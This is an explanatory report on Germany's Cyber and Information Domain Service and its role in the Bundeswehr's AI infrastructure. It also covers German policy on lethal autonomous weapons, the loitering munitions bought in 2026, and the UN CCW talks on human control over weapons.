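# Germany's Cyber and Information Domain Service in the German debate on military AI and autonomous weapons

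## What CIR is, and who decides German policy on military AI

The Cyber and Information Domain Service (Cyber- und Informationsraum, CIR) is one of the four services of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, alongside the army, air force and navy. It runs and defends military computer networks, conducts cyber operations and electronic warfare, and supplies the other services with intelligence and maps. It also leads the construction of the infrastructure that the Bundeswehr plans to use to train, distribute and update its artificial intelligence. The German government rejects lethal autonomous weapon systems (roughly, weapons that select and attack people with no human control) and argues internationally for a ban. CIR's leaders say their own AI processes data and supports human decisions, which would put the service's work outside the debate over such weapons. The extent to which it is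 outside that debate depends on what CIR does with AI and who sets the limits.

### The service and its headquarters

The Defence Ministry (Bundesministerium der Verteidigung, BMVg) set up CIR on 1 April 2017. A 2016 government strategy had made the Interior Ministry responsible for cyber security and the Bundeswehr responsible for cyber defence, and the new body was to pool the Bundeswehr's existing specialists and add more. The BMVg's *Der Organissationsbereich Cyber- und Informationsraum (OrgBer CIR)* (2021), a background paper by CIR's press office, gives this history. CIR was then still an "organisational area", like the medical service. It became a full service (Teilstreitkraft) in spring 2024, when Defence Minister Boris Pistorius reorganised the armed forces. In September 2025 CIR's chief contributed an article to a special issue of the public-sector newspaper Behörden Spiegel (2025)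 with a title ending "Was ist das?" (what is that?), which suggests the change needed explaining.

The service has about 12,000 soldiers, according to Bundeswehr figures reported in Linnemann's *Nach 8 Monaten* (2026). Its headquarters, the Kommando Cyber- und Informationsraum (KdoCIR), is in Bonn, and its commander has the title of Inspector. Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos was the first. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, until then chief of staff at KdoCIR, took over on 25 September 2020 and still held the post in November 2026. According to the Bundeswehr's *Curriculum Vitae Inspekteur Cyber- und Informationsraum*, Daum earned a computer science degree, commanded a fast attack craft and later served as chief operating officer at NATO's communications agency.

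KdoCIR is the service's headquarters. It plans and leads operations, advances digitalisation across the Bundeswehr and is responsible for the Bundeswehr's information security, among other duties listed in *CIR 2.0*, a Bundeswehr brochure on the service's restructuring. Other units do most of the practical work, and some of them write their own AI. The Bundeswehr's *Kleines Team entwickelt Künstliche Intelligenz für die Elektronische Kampfführung* (2026) describes one such unit, a small team in Nienburg that develops AI for electronic warfare (locating, intercepting and jamming an enemy's radio and radar signals) and tests it directly with the troops.

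CIR's tasks extend well beyond cyber operations. The service operates and protects the Bundeswehr's IT at home and on deployment. It also evaluates reconnaissance and turns it into situation reports. Its cyber units can enter an opponent's networks to collect or manipulate information, and its "operational communication" troops work on the information environment where the Bundeswehr is deployed. Its geographers produce paper and digital maps. The 2021 paper accordingly describes CIR as both supporting the other services and planning and leading its own operations, with the other services supporting it if necessary.

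The Bundeswehr calls these operations "non-kinetic". *Cyber- und Informationsraum*, its brochure for general readers, applies the term to cyber operations, operational communication and electromagnetic warfare, and also describes all three as offensive. The term means only that CIR does not itself fire anything. CIR's press office noted in 2021 that operations in this domain can have physical effects, and at a great distance from their source. The term also does not cover the possibility that an enabler's product may end up in a weapon that another service fires.

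### Who makes the rules

The Defence Ministry (BMVg) sets the rules on military AI through its department for Innovation and Cyber, which Lieutenant General Michael Vetter has headed since October 2025, according to AIDAQ's conference biography *Michael Vetter*. Vetter is also the ministry's chief information officer. The BMVg organisation chart shows a subdivision for research, innovation and AI beneath him, and a more detailed BMVg chart lists one of its units as responsible for AI and data governance. CIR is a separate organisation that carries out the department's rules, although the two are in constant contact and officers move between them. For example, Major General Armin Fleischmann, Daum's deputy since November 2026, helped build up the cyber and IT structures from inside the ministry before working at KdoCIR.

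Parliament has a say through the defence budget and through mandates for armed missions abroad. The Bundestag passes the budget, and its budget committee must separately approve any contract worth more than 25 million euros. The Bundeswehr's *Beschaffung* (2025), an overview of procurement, treats this "25-Mio-Vorlage" as the first step in getting equipment to the troops. The Bundestag must also give a mandate for every armed mission abroad. When members of the opposition party AfD asked whether parliament would decide in detail on ethical rules of engagement for AI-supported systems, the Bundesregierung (federal government) pointed to these mandates, in which parliament sets the framework of a mission. Its written answer of 1 April, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), leaves the detail to the executive. Mandates also give parliament only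 limited control over CIR's AI work, because building a cloud or training a model in Germany is not an armed mission. Parliament's control over that work is mainly financial.

The Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry represent Germany in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the government stated in the same answer, and the rank of the delegates depends on the meeting. The reply does not mention CIR, so the service has no separate representation at the talks, though one of its officers may sometimes sit in the delegation as an adviser. The AfD members also asked how Germany stays consistent if it argues for prohibitions in Geneva while helping to write NATO's technical standards for autonomous systems. The government answered that the responsible units work closely together.

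The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and certain mines and incendiaries. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed LAWS on behalf of the member states. Despite the group's name, governments send diplomats and officials who speak on instruction. The GGE and the conferences to which it reports decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. One government can block a rule that nearly all the others want, or bargain it down until it requires little. In the preamble to their questions, the AfD members blamed the consensus requirement for the slow pace of the talks. The government declined to endorse the preamble as a whole, though the existence of the requirement is not in dispute.

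### The AI concept of April 2026

No treaty on LAWS binds the Bundeswehr, so it follows national rules within the limits of existing international law. The central document is the BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), directive K-9000/102, in force since 9 April 2026 and usually called the AI concept. In *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*, an interview with Vetter, Locker and Brink (2026) remarked that the revised concept had taken many years. The concept covers everything from weapons to office software. It is based on weighing risks, and officials must include the risk of *not* using AI. The ministry's stated guideline for applying the concept is to enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying that use. The ministry also complains in the document that public debate often wrongly equates AI in the Bundeswehr with LAWS.

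The public can read only an edited version of the classified concept. The government told parliament that the concept had 46 pages without its annexes and set out the necessary measures along a roadmap. The main text of the public version ends on page 36, though different typesetting may account for some of the missing pages. Its table of contents lists no roadmap, so outsiders can see the division of labour but not the timetable.

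The ministry gives CIR two tasks. The first, set out in section 3.2.1, is coordination. Every part of the Bundeswehr must examine for itself what AI could do for it. CIR coordinates their approaches to using and developing AI, looks for useful overlaps, and ensures that development works across land, air, sea and cyberspace and that the civilian branches can connect. This role is considerable, but it does not include a power of approval. The ministry also does not assign CIR the job of putting AI into weapons. For that, the section prescribes "software-defined defence", meaning equipment whose abilities can change through new software, but it names no service as responsible.

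CIR's second and more concrete task, in section 3.2.3, is to lead (Federführung) the rollout of an AI infrastructure for the ministry's entire area of responsibility. The infrastructure is meant to connect the developers with the AI in the field, and to extend from central computing centres to vehicles, aircraft, ships and individual soldiers.

### From the central cloud to the platform and back

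The ministry divides this infrastructure into a part "for" operations, where developers build and improve models, and a part "in" operations, where troops use them and collect new data. Suppose the Bundeswehr wants a model that picks out military vehicles in aerial images. (The example is an illustration; the procedure is the ministry's.)

Work begins in a central cloud, which stores the model and its training data and provides the computing power to develop, adapt and test the model. The technical core is a set of shared analysis and simulation services on the Bundeswehr's private cloud. CIR has the lead, but BWI, the federally owned company that runs much of the Bundeswehr's IT, is to operate the cloud. Because some of the images will be secret, the cloud has to restrict who may receive which data and models, and to log events. The government says that when the Bundeswehr tests or uses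 AI from companies such as Helsing, the training data stay on servers in Germany or elsewhere in the EU.

Before anyone uses the model, specialists who were not directly involved in its development must validate it on data not used in training. They check how accurate it is, whether it still works with altered inputs and how it behaves when something goes wrong. High-risk systems must also pass, at a minimum, what the ministry calls zero-failure tests. The model then needs a conformity check against law, ethical norms and NATO's principles, followed by formal permission for use. If it is part of a weapon, it also undergoes a separate legal review, which international law requires for new weapons.

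The model then goes to the platforms. An aircraft or a ship cannot rely on a fast link to a data centre in Germany, so smaller computers on board or nearby do the calculations, which is known as edge computing. These local systems can also modify the models they receive from the centre where necessary. They are more limited than the cloud, above all in computing power and electricity, and the ministry tells planners to allow for those limits in edge AI on "Waffenträger" (weapon carriers). The infrastructure that CIR leads is thus meant to serve platforms that carry weapons as well as headquarters and offices.

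If the opponent has repainted its vehicles or hidden them under nets, the model will start to miss them. Automatic monitoring during the mission should show the decline. The new images then go back for retraining, which the ministry requires when the underlying data have changed substantially or performance drops. The improved model must be validated again and can then be sent to the platform during the operation as an "in-mission update". A central management system tracks the deployed AI across all platforms. The ministry wants this cycle repeated relatively often, particularly for weapon systems.

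That wish conflicts somewhat with the checks. Retraining always requires a new validation, but only "substantial" changes to the system require a new conformity check. In the vehicle example, adding a few hundred images of camouflaged trucks might count as routine maintenance, whereas teaching the model to recognise a new class of target looks like a change in the system's purpose. Somebody has to decide which changes are substantial, perhaps during an operation, and much of the checks' practical value will depend on who decides and how fast.

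### Two Chief AI Officers and a council

The government told parliament in April that the ministry had created "the post" of Chief AI Officer, but the AI concept describes two such posts. One officer steers AI at the strategic level across the ministry's whole area of responsibility. This officer chairs the Chief AI Officer Council and represents Germany's position in international bodies on cyber policy, in NATO and in the EU; the UN weapons talks are not on the list. The other officer, who is a member of the council, coordinates AI operationally for the Bundeswehr by following projects through to completion, advising on them and helping the branches find uses for AI.

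The council sets principles and guidelines for the use of AI, drafts strategies and regulations, and keeps an overview of what is going on. The ministry insists that the council leaves existing responsibilities unchanged, and places the arrangement under its chief information officer, Vetter.

The public record does not make clear who the Bundeswehr's Chief AI Officer is, or whether that person sits in CIR. Neither the concept nor the government's answer names a holder or attaches the post to a headquarters. CIR would be a natural place for it, because the service's coordinating task under section 3.2.1 closely resembles the officer's job description. However, Linnemann's list of the functions that Fleischmann took on as deputy Inspector includes command of CIR's troops and the post of Chief Security Officer of the Bundeswehr, but not that of Chief AI Officer. The post's location matters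 because the council drafts rules, and with the post in CIR, the service would help write regulations that it otherwise only receives.

Even then, the two ministries would still decide German policy on autonomous weapons. CIR is involved indirectly, leading the rollout of the infrastructure through which the Bundeswehr is to train, distribute and update its AI models, including those on weapon carriers. The ministry's rules depend partly on that infrastructure. For example, a retrained model must be validated again before it reaches a weapon, and the ministry wants quality checks, release procedures and separate technical platforms to keep development apart from live use.

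## The autonomous weapons that Germany rejects

In November 2021 the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) and the Free Democrats (FDP) agreed on a programme for their new government, *Mehr Fortschritt wagen*. In its disarmament section, the parties reject lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely beyond human control ("Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab"). They also promise to work actively to have such weapons outlawed internationally ("internationale Ächtung").

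Both sentences are ambiguous. German puts a comma before every relative clause, so the words about human control could describe all LAWS or only some of them. On the second reading, the parties did not object to lethal autonomous weapons over which people keep some control. "Ächtung" can mean either a treaty ban or a shared political condemnation, and German governments had already used that latitude. *Rüstungskontrolle für die nächste Bundesregierung* (Fichtlscherer, Fuhrhop et al., 2021), a set of recommendations by peace researchers in Hamburg, dates the first promise of "Ächtung" to the 2013 coalition agreement. The German section of IPPNW, an international physicians' organisation against nuclear war, noted in its comment on the 2021 agreement that the governing parties had repeated the promise in 2018. At the UN, however, Germany and France proposed only a non-binding political declaration.

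The 2021 agreement rejected LAWS but also said the parties would allow the Bundeswehr to arm its drones within the legislative period, because armed drones could help protect soldiers on missions abroad. The parties attached conditions, including binding and transparent rules, attention to ethical concerns and a rejection of extrajudicial killings. The two positions are compatible as long as a person steers the drone and decides when it fires, but they start to conflict as software takes over more of that work. For weapons between remotely controlled drones and fully autonomous systems, the parties promised only early arms-control initiatives on AI and other new weapons technology.

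The foreign and defence chapter of the coalition agreement between CDU, CSU and SPD (2025) does not mention autonomous weapons. It has one general sentence on arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament, which it describes as a long-term goal. The parties promise to promote new technologies and bring them into the armed forces, including AI, unmanned systems (combat-capable ones too), electronic warfare, cyber, software-defined defence and cloud applications. Much of that list is CIR's field of work. The government nevertheless restated its rejection of LAWS in 2026, but only the Defence Ministry's AI concept specifies which weapons this covers.

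### The definition in footnote 11

The Defence Ministry (BMVg) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a weapon system meant primarily to use lethal force solely against people. The system must also perceive its surroundings and internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence and control. A weapon has to meet all of these conditions to count as a LAWS. The ministry agreed the wording with the Foreign Office and put it in a footnote to its complaint that the public wrongly equates military AI with LAWS.

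The first condition is the weapon's purpose. A weapon that its makers meant primarily to destroy radars falls outside the definition, even if troops regularly use it to kill people. "Lethal" excludes weapons that only injure or incapacitate. "Solely against persons" ("allein gegen Personen") is stricter still, because most weapons that can kill a person can also destroy a vehicle or a building. A drone built to hunt individual soldiers would qualify, but few other weapons would.

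The words "ohne jegliche menschliche Einflussnahme und Kontrolle" exclude all human influence. If they are taken literally, no weapon could fit that description, because people choose the training data, load the software and launch the weapon. In the German sentence the phrase modifies the verbs that follow it, so it may mean only that nobody intervenes while the weapon perceives, assesses and decides. The footnote does not specify when human influence has to end, though, and a commander who sets a search area and a time limit before launch has influenced what the weapon will attack.

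The footnote's wording is also a problem. Its conditions include deciding, acting rationally and learning, but earlier in the same document the ministry warns that words such as "learn", "see" and "think" are simplifications when applied to AI, which processes data without awareness or intention. Much existing software decides and learns in a technical sense, while by the ministry's own account no machine does so in the human sense.

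The emphasis on learning predates the AI concept. In April 2018 Germany told the GGE that LAWS are weapon systems that completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their use, and that autonomy requires the ability to learn and develop self-awareness. The 2026 version replaces self-awareness with perception of an "internal state", a far more modest and realistic requirement that any drone monitoring its own battery meets. The footnote also narrows the definition by adding conditions on the weapon's purpose and targets.

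The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person launches the weapon or switches it on. Its sensors then compare what they register with a general target profile, and a match triggers the attack, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The definition covers weapons that target people and weapons that target objects such as tanks, whether or not their software learns. Some air-defence systems that have been in service for decades are autonomous weapons by this definition. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those with effects that nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the others.

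### Crewed vehicles and fixed software

Suppose a drone searches an area for armoured vehicles, picks one and destroys it without any further human decision, killing the soldiers inside. The ICRC would class this drone as an autonomous weapon, but it is not a LAWS under footnote 11 because its makers built it to destroy vehicles.

There is a case for leaving such weapons out. A tank is easier to recognise as a military target than a person, who may be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer with a rifle, and may be wounded or trying to surrender. Ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles also attack objects, and hardly anyone wants to ban those. But the exemption could cover missile defence without covering attacks on crewed vehicles, and a drone may hit a bus that it mistakes for a military vehicle. The exemption is also very wide in practice. The Bundeswehr's AI infrastructure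 could train and distribute a model that finds military vehicles in aerial images, and that model could guide such a drone all the way to its target without making the drone a LAWS.

A weapon could instead hunt people by recognising human figures, choosing among them and firing, with nobody able to intervene after launch. If its developers froze the software before delivery, it would not learn in use. On a strict reading of the footnote it would therefore not be a LAWS, though most people would probably call it a killer robot.

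The learning condition is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's own safety rules. Every retrained model needs a new validation, so a weapon that rewrote its own software in mid-mission would break those rules. If engineers instead retrain the model centrally and send it back to the weapon, people have influenced it, and the weapon does not meet the condition on human influence. It seems to follow that no weapon that complies with the Bundeswehr's procedures can be a LAWS. However, the BMVg wants to automate risk monitoring, testing and validation, including any retraining, as a process that projects submit for certification. That could bring learning closer to the weapon, although people would still have designed and certified the process.

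### The loitering munitions of 2026

On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved buying two loitering munitions, the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from Stark Defence, both German companies. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the first orders at 4,300 HX-2 and 2,200 Virtus, with each order worth about €270 million. If all of that money were spent on the drones themselves, an HX-2 would cost roughly €63,000 and a Virtus €123,000. The drones will go first to the German brigade in Lithuania. Großwald expects deliveries from early 2027, while STARK (2026) promised to begin deliveries in 2026.

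The ministry had planned for contracts that could grow to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to DroneXL (2026). Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reported that the committee capped each at €1 billion and that the ministry must seek its approval again for any orders beyond that. The dpa news agency's report *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) mentions plans for tens of thousands of drones, with the arms company Rheinmetall as a possible third supplier. Tassev reported in the newspaper junge Welt that the ministry later asked the committee to approve a Rheinmetall munition as well.

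Much less is public about how these weapons find their targets. Fiorenza, in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*, describes the HX-2 as "AI-enabled". When Helsing unveiled it in December 2024, the company said that it could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data link, and that a human operator would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A person *in* the loop normally has to approve an attack, whereas a person *on* the loop watches and can stop it only if the link still works. Stark says the Virtus has a range of over 130 kilometres and can fly for up to 90 minutes, long enough for the situation on the ground to change after launch or for an enemy to jam the radio. The Jerusalem Post wrote that one drone can return to its operator if it detects no target, which suggests that the drone does some of the searching itself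 but doesn't establish whether it or the operator chooses the target.

The last phase of flight could work in two ways. In one, the operator sees a truck on the video feed and marks it, and the software keeps the drone on course for that truck after the link fails. Because a person has chosen the target, the weapon is probably not autonomous in the ICRC's sense. In the other, the operator assigns an area and a type of target, and the drone finds and strikes a truck that no person has seen. The ICRC would call that an autonomous weapon.

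Neither version is a LAWS under footnote 11. The munition can attack vehicles and equipment as well as people, a person launches it and sets its task, and its software can recognise trucks without learning from its attacks. It is also not "completely" beyond human control, in the 2021 coalition's words, at least until the link fails. Germany could therefore buy either version without contradicting its rejection of LAWS.

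Little of the political argument before the vote concerned the choice of targets. IMI (2026), a research group close to the peace movement, complained that the Bundeswehr was about to get its first explicit attack drones with hardly any political debate, while the public discussed whether they worked. That was a reasonable question. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Virtus missed both of its targets during an exercise in Kenya in November 2025, and that it had failed twice in a Bundeswehr trial a few days earlier, when one drone veered off course and its battery caught fire. Stark maintains that joint testing with the Bundeswehr showed that the weapon is accurate and reliable. The conditions that the committee reportedly attached were about spending and reporting. The 2021 coalition had at least promised binding rules and ethical scrutiny for drones meant to protect soldiers abroad.

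### The demand for a wider ban

Researchers in AI and computer science, mostly at Oxford, appealed to the three parties of the 2021 coalition while they were still negotiating. Their appeal of 1 November 2021, *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021), published in the German computer scientists' journal *FIfF-Kommunikation*, asked the parties not to arm the Bundeswehr's drones and to include armed drones in any ban on autonomous weapons.

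The researchers' main argument was that every modern remote-controlled armed drone is only a software update away from being a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that nobody can prove whether the update has happened. Other states can check whether a government has kept its word not to arm its drones, but they cannot see a gradual increase in autonomy. The researchers also feared that an incident or a false alarm could activate autonomous weapons and start an escalation that nobody could stop. They objected on principle that a machine registers a person only as a long list of numbers and does not understand what a life is worth. As a warning, they cited a June 2021 UN report that a drone had probably carried out a fully autonomous attack in Libya, although the UN could not confirm it.

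The software-update argument was somewhat overstated for the drones of 2021, because a large aircraft that streams video to a distant pilot does not necessarily carry the sensors and computers to find targets alone. The argument fits the new loitering munitions better. A drone like the HX-2 already has AI on board, and going from following a marked truck to choosing one may well take only a change in software. If the Bundeswehr sends such updates through the AI infrastructure whose rollout CIR leads, the service will be handling the software that determines how autonomous the weapon is. The researchers' proposed ban on all armed drones is harder to defend, because it would also remove those that a person controls from launch to impact. The coalition followed the appeal in rejecting LAWS but allowed armed drones.

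IPPNW thought a new dynamic was possible under the 2021 coalition, but it did not find Germany's position credible while billions were going into FCAS, a planned European combat aircraft system that includes armed drones. It suggested that campaigners hold the parties to their own statements by pressing for the narrowest possible uses of armed drones and raising the matter whenever the Bundestag voted on a military mission. That approach does not apply to the munitions for Lithuania, because the brigade there serves as a NATO deterrent and does not need a Bundestag mandate.

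The German members of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, want a treaty. The best known is Facing Finance, a Berlin group that has campaigned on the issue for years. The coalition calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people cannot meaningfully control, with binding rules for the rest. The ban would cover a weapon that hunts people with fixed software, and the rules would at least regulate a drone that chooses which trucks to attack. In 2021 the campaign counted 30 states in favour of a ban, most of them developing countries with less advanced technology, as Fichtlscherer and colleagues reported. Germany, which had first promised an Ächtung eight years earlier, was not among them.

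### The case for a narrow ban

The obvious objection to the definition in footnote 11 is that a ban based on it would prohibit almost nothing that exists. Elvira Rosert, who wrote the chapter on autonomy in the report by Fichtlscherer and colleagues, gives a reason why any definition of this type is problematic. Earlier bans each covered a recognisable category of weapon and rested on an established principle of humanitarian law, usually the duty to distinguish between combatants and civilians. Autonomy is a capability that engineers can build into many different systems, so a ban on one kind of machine misses the same capability in another. Rosert recommended writing a general requirement of meaningful human control into international law, which would make it illegal to use any weapon without such control.

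Defenders of a narrow ban can answer that a prohibition need not cover existing weapons to be useful. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had brought them into wide use, under the same convention as the current talks on LAWS. States can agree more easily when they don't have to scrap weapons they already own. A narrow ban would also still allow air defence systems, and it can leave other weapons with autonomous functions to regulation, as in the two-tier approach that Germany supports.

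This is a good argument for a narrow ban but a weaker one for Germany's definition. The laser ban covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness as their sole combat function *or as one of* their combat functions. The German text uses "primarily" and "solely", so a manufacturer could escape the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The definition is also not especially clear, because an inspector would have to establish whether a drone "acts rationally". Germany's caution had not won over the main opponents by 2021, when Rosert listed Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States among the states that rejected a ban.

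The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly but proposes only a short list of prohibitions. It would count a drone that chooses which trucks to attack as an autonomous weapon, which states may permit within limits. Under Germany's definition the same drone is not a LAWS, so any limits on it have to come from general rules on human control. The ministry is therefore right, on its own definition, that people should not equate the Bundeswehr's AI with LAWS. But that definition is so narrow that it excludes almost any AI that CIR could build, including software that selects targets.

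## Human control and Germany's position in the UN talks

Germany's definition of LAWS covers so few weapons that most limits on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomy have to come from the principle of human control. German diplomats have promoted that principle in the GGE for years, but the kind of agreement they want has changed.

### From a political declaration to a ban and rules

In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration on LAWS and a later code of conduct, neither of them legally binding. Two years later the states in the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, also non-binding. The states affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed that humans and machines may interact in various ways at various stages of a weapon's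 life. A government can therefore argue that careful design and testing count as human involvement, even if nobody approves the individual attack.

Germany, France and five other European states put forward the two-tier approach in 2022. Under it, states would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. In the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution, Germany voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and for another a year later. In a November 2024 paper for the CCW's member states, Germany (2024) promised to keep working towards "an effective prohibition" of fully autonomous weapons and towards regulation of other weapons with autonomous functions. It wanted the prohibition to be part of the CCW, where Russia or the United States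 can veto it.

In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 member states, including Germany and France, and three observer states declared themselves ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the GGE's "rolling text". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, this was a draft that the chair kept revising. Fourteen of the 42 states belonged to NATO, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain did not join. The declaration was a real change from Germany's position in 2017, although an "instrument" can still be non-binding.

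The German government restated its position in its parliamentary answer of 1 April 2026. It distinguished three classes of weapon: those with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons and seeks an international ban on them. It also wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions, but did not say whether these rules should be binding.

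The fully autonomous class is broader than the definition of LAWS that the Defence Ministry put into force eight days later. The answer does not require that the weapon be meant solely for use against people or that it learn. A drone that hunts vehicles without human control would therefore belong to the class that Germany wants to ban, but it would not be a LAWS under footnote 11. However, the government did not explain where control ends, and the rest of the classification depends on that.

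Other supporters of a two-tier approach, including the Red Cross, would ban more weapons than Germany would. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, describes one such approach, which would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of the weapons it does not ban. For example, a commander might order a weapon to find and attack soldiers in one stretch of trench for ten minutes, and take responsibility for it. The Red Cross would ban this weapon because it targets people, while Germany could classify it as a weapon with autonomous functions under human control and only regulate it.

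### The November 2026 conference

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript. In *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Rohrbach (2026) describes how US and Russian delegates attacked wording that had seemed settled for years. To reach consensus, states removed the references to ethical standards and human rights, as well as a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or removed guidance on applying existing law, including on when a weapon needs a new legal review, for example after a software update. This leaves it largely to national rules to determine when the Bundeswehr, which wants to update the AI in its weapons frequently, must repeat these reviews.

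The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Germany was not a sponsor, although all seven countries had joined it in the 2025 statement. Rohrbach saw promise in another proposal, by the Peruvian chair of the responsible committee, to draft a new protocol to the convention by 2028.

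On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The United States and Russia in particular reject any regulation beyond existing international law, as Rohrbach noted when the conference opened. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

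Germany thus got a deadline for an expert draft, but no ban or rules. In a paper completed ten days before the conference, the Bundestag's researchers had judged a binding protocol rather unlikely. Germany also works in forums where no country has a veto. For instance, it endorsed the conclusions of a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI, and the government says it takes them into account in all relevant regulations. Such conclusions are political commitments, and what they require of the Bundeswehr depends on how the Defence Ministry interprets them.

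### The conditions for human control

On human control, the BMVg cites the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, which the French president's office published on 11 February 2025. In its AI concept, the ministry describes this as Germany's political commitment to develop, introduce and use military AI with context-appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force, exercised within a responsible chain of command. The ministry concedes that states do not yet agree on how to put human control into practice. Together with France, it wants all CCW member states to commit to minimum conditions, and section 3.3.5 of the concept lists nine.

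Several of the conditions apply long before a mission. People must test and certify the weapon for reliability, safety and predictability, and secure it against unwanted access. They must also carry out the legal review that international law requires. Those who work with the weapon need suitable training. They must understand how it functions, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it, and be able to evaluate and monitor its reliability.

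For the mission itself, people set and validate the rules for using the weapon. They also set precise limits, including on the objective, types of target, duration and area. They are responsible for those limits, for the decision to use the weapon and for any violation of humanitarian law. Nobody may use such a weapon outside a responsible human chain of command.

A drone released over a region and programmed to attack whatever it classifies as hostile would fail several of these requirements. But none of the nine requires a person to see the target, approve the attack or be able to call it off. Observing a weapon's reliability could include watching it during an attack, but the observer may not be able to stop the attack. The Bundestag's researchers, by contrast, include monitoring and effective means of intervention among the criteria for meaningful control, along with understanding, predictability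 and responsibility. The ministry describes its list as incomplete, so it could add a power to intervene without changing its approach.

The condition on responsibility also leaves much unclear. When the AfD members asked who would be responsible under international law if a software fault led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government replied that it could assess this only in a specific case. That answer may be legally sound, but a commander who has to take responsibility for such a weapon would probably want a clearer one.

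### Control without interaction

The ministry's list makes sense only in light of the distinction it draws earlier in the concept between human control and human interaction. Interaction means a person's part in selecting and engaging the target. The ministry says this should take place "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires it. The amount needed depends on the situation, and may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in a city.

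Without this distinction, the ministry would have trouble explaining weapons the Bundeswehr already owns. Frank Sauer, who works at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, points out in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* that the Patriot air-defence system and the combat systems of German frigates can already select and engage targets themselves. The chapter, apparently from 2022, was published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU. In a written statement to the Bundestag, Sauer divided an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, select, engage and assess. A weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it completes the whole cycle without human control.

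A frigate's crew on the high seas, for example, may expect an attack by cruise missiles. Engineers have tested the ship's defences, lawyers have reviewed them, and the crew has trained with them. The navy's command has set the rules of engagement. The captain decides that the threat justifies automatic mode and limits it to objects that approach the ship above a certain speed and within a certain radius, for as long as the danger lasts. The system then detects a missile, calculates its path, chooses an interceptor, fires and checks for a hit on its own. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about 18 seconds, so an officer can switch the system off but can hardly judge every target. The ministry would call this human control without interaction, and Sauer agrees that a crew can control such a system effectively without constantly intervening.

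A Patriot battery on land can divide the work in the same way, but it may be protecting a city or an airfield, with airliners and friendly jets nearby. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The ministry accepts less interaction in the air and at sea because of the distance from civilians, but that therefore does not fully explain why missile defence is acceptable. The target seems to matter more, since an incoming missile has nobody on board and few other objects fly like one. If the battery may also fire at aircraft, a person should check each target wherever time allows, even over open water.

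A strike in a city is much harder. Suppose infantry soldiers launch a loitering munition against enemy armoured vehicles. Their commander can fulfil all nine conditions. The operators have trained, the software has passed its tests, and the commander has limited the attack to armoured vehicles in four streets for fifteen minutes. If the munition then operates on its own, it will strike the first armoured vehicle it finds. It may not recognise that the crew is surrendering, or that a family has come out of a cellar next to the vehicle since the commander set the limits. Humanitarian law requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and both can change within minutes. The Bundestag's researchers note that autonomous weapons have limited ability to make complex legal judgements of this kind. Sauer concludes that in this setting a person must select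 and engage the target, for ethical and legal reasons.

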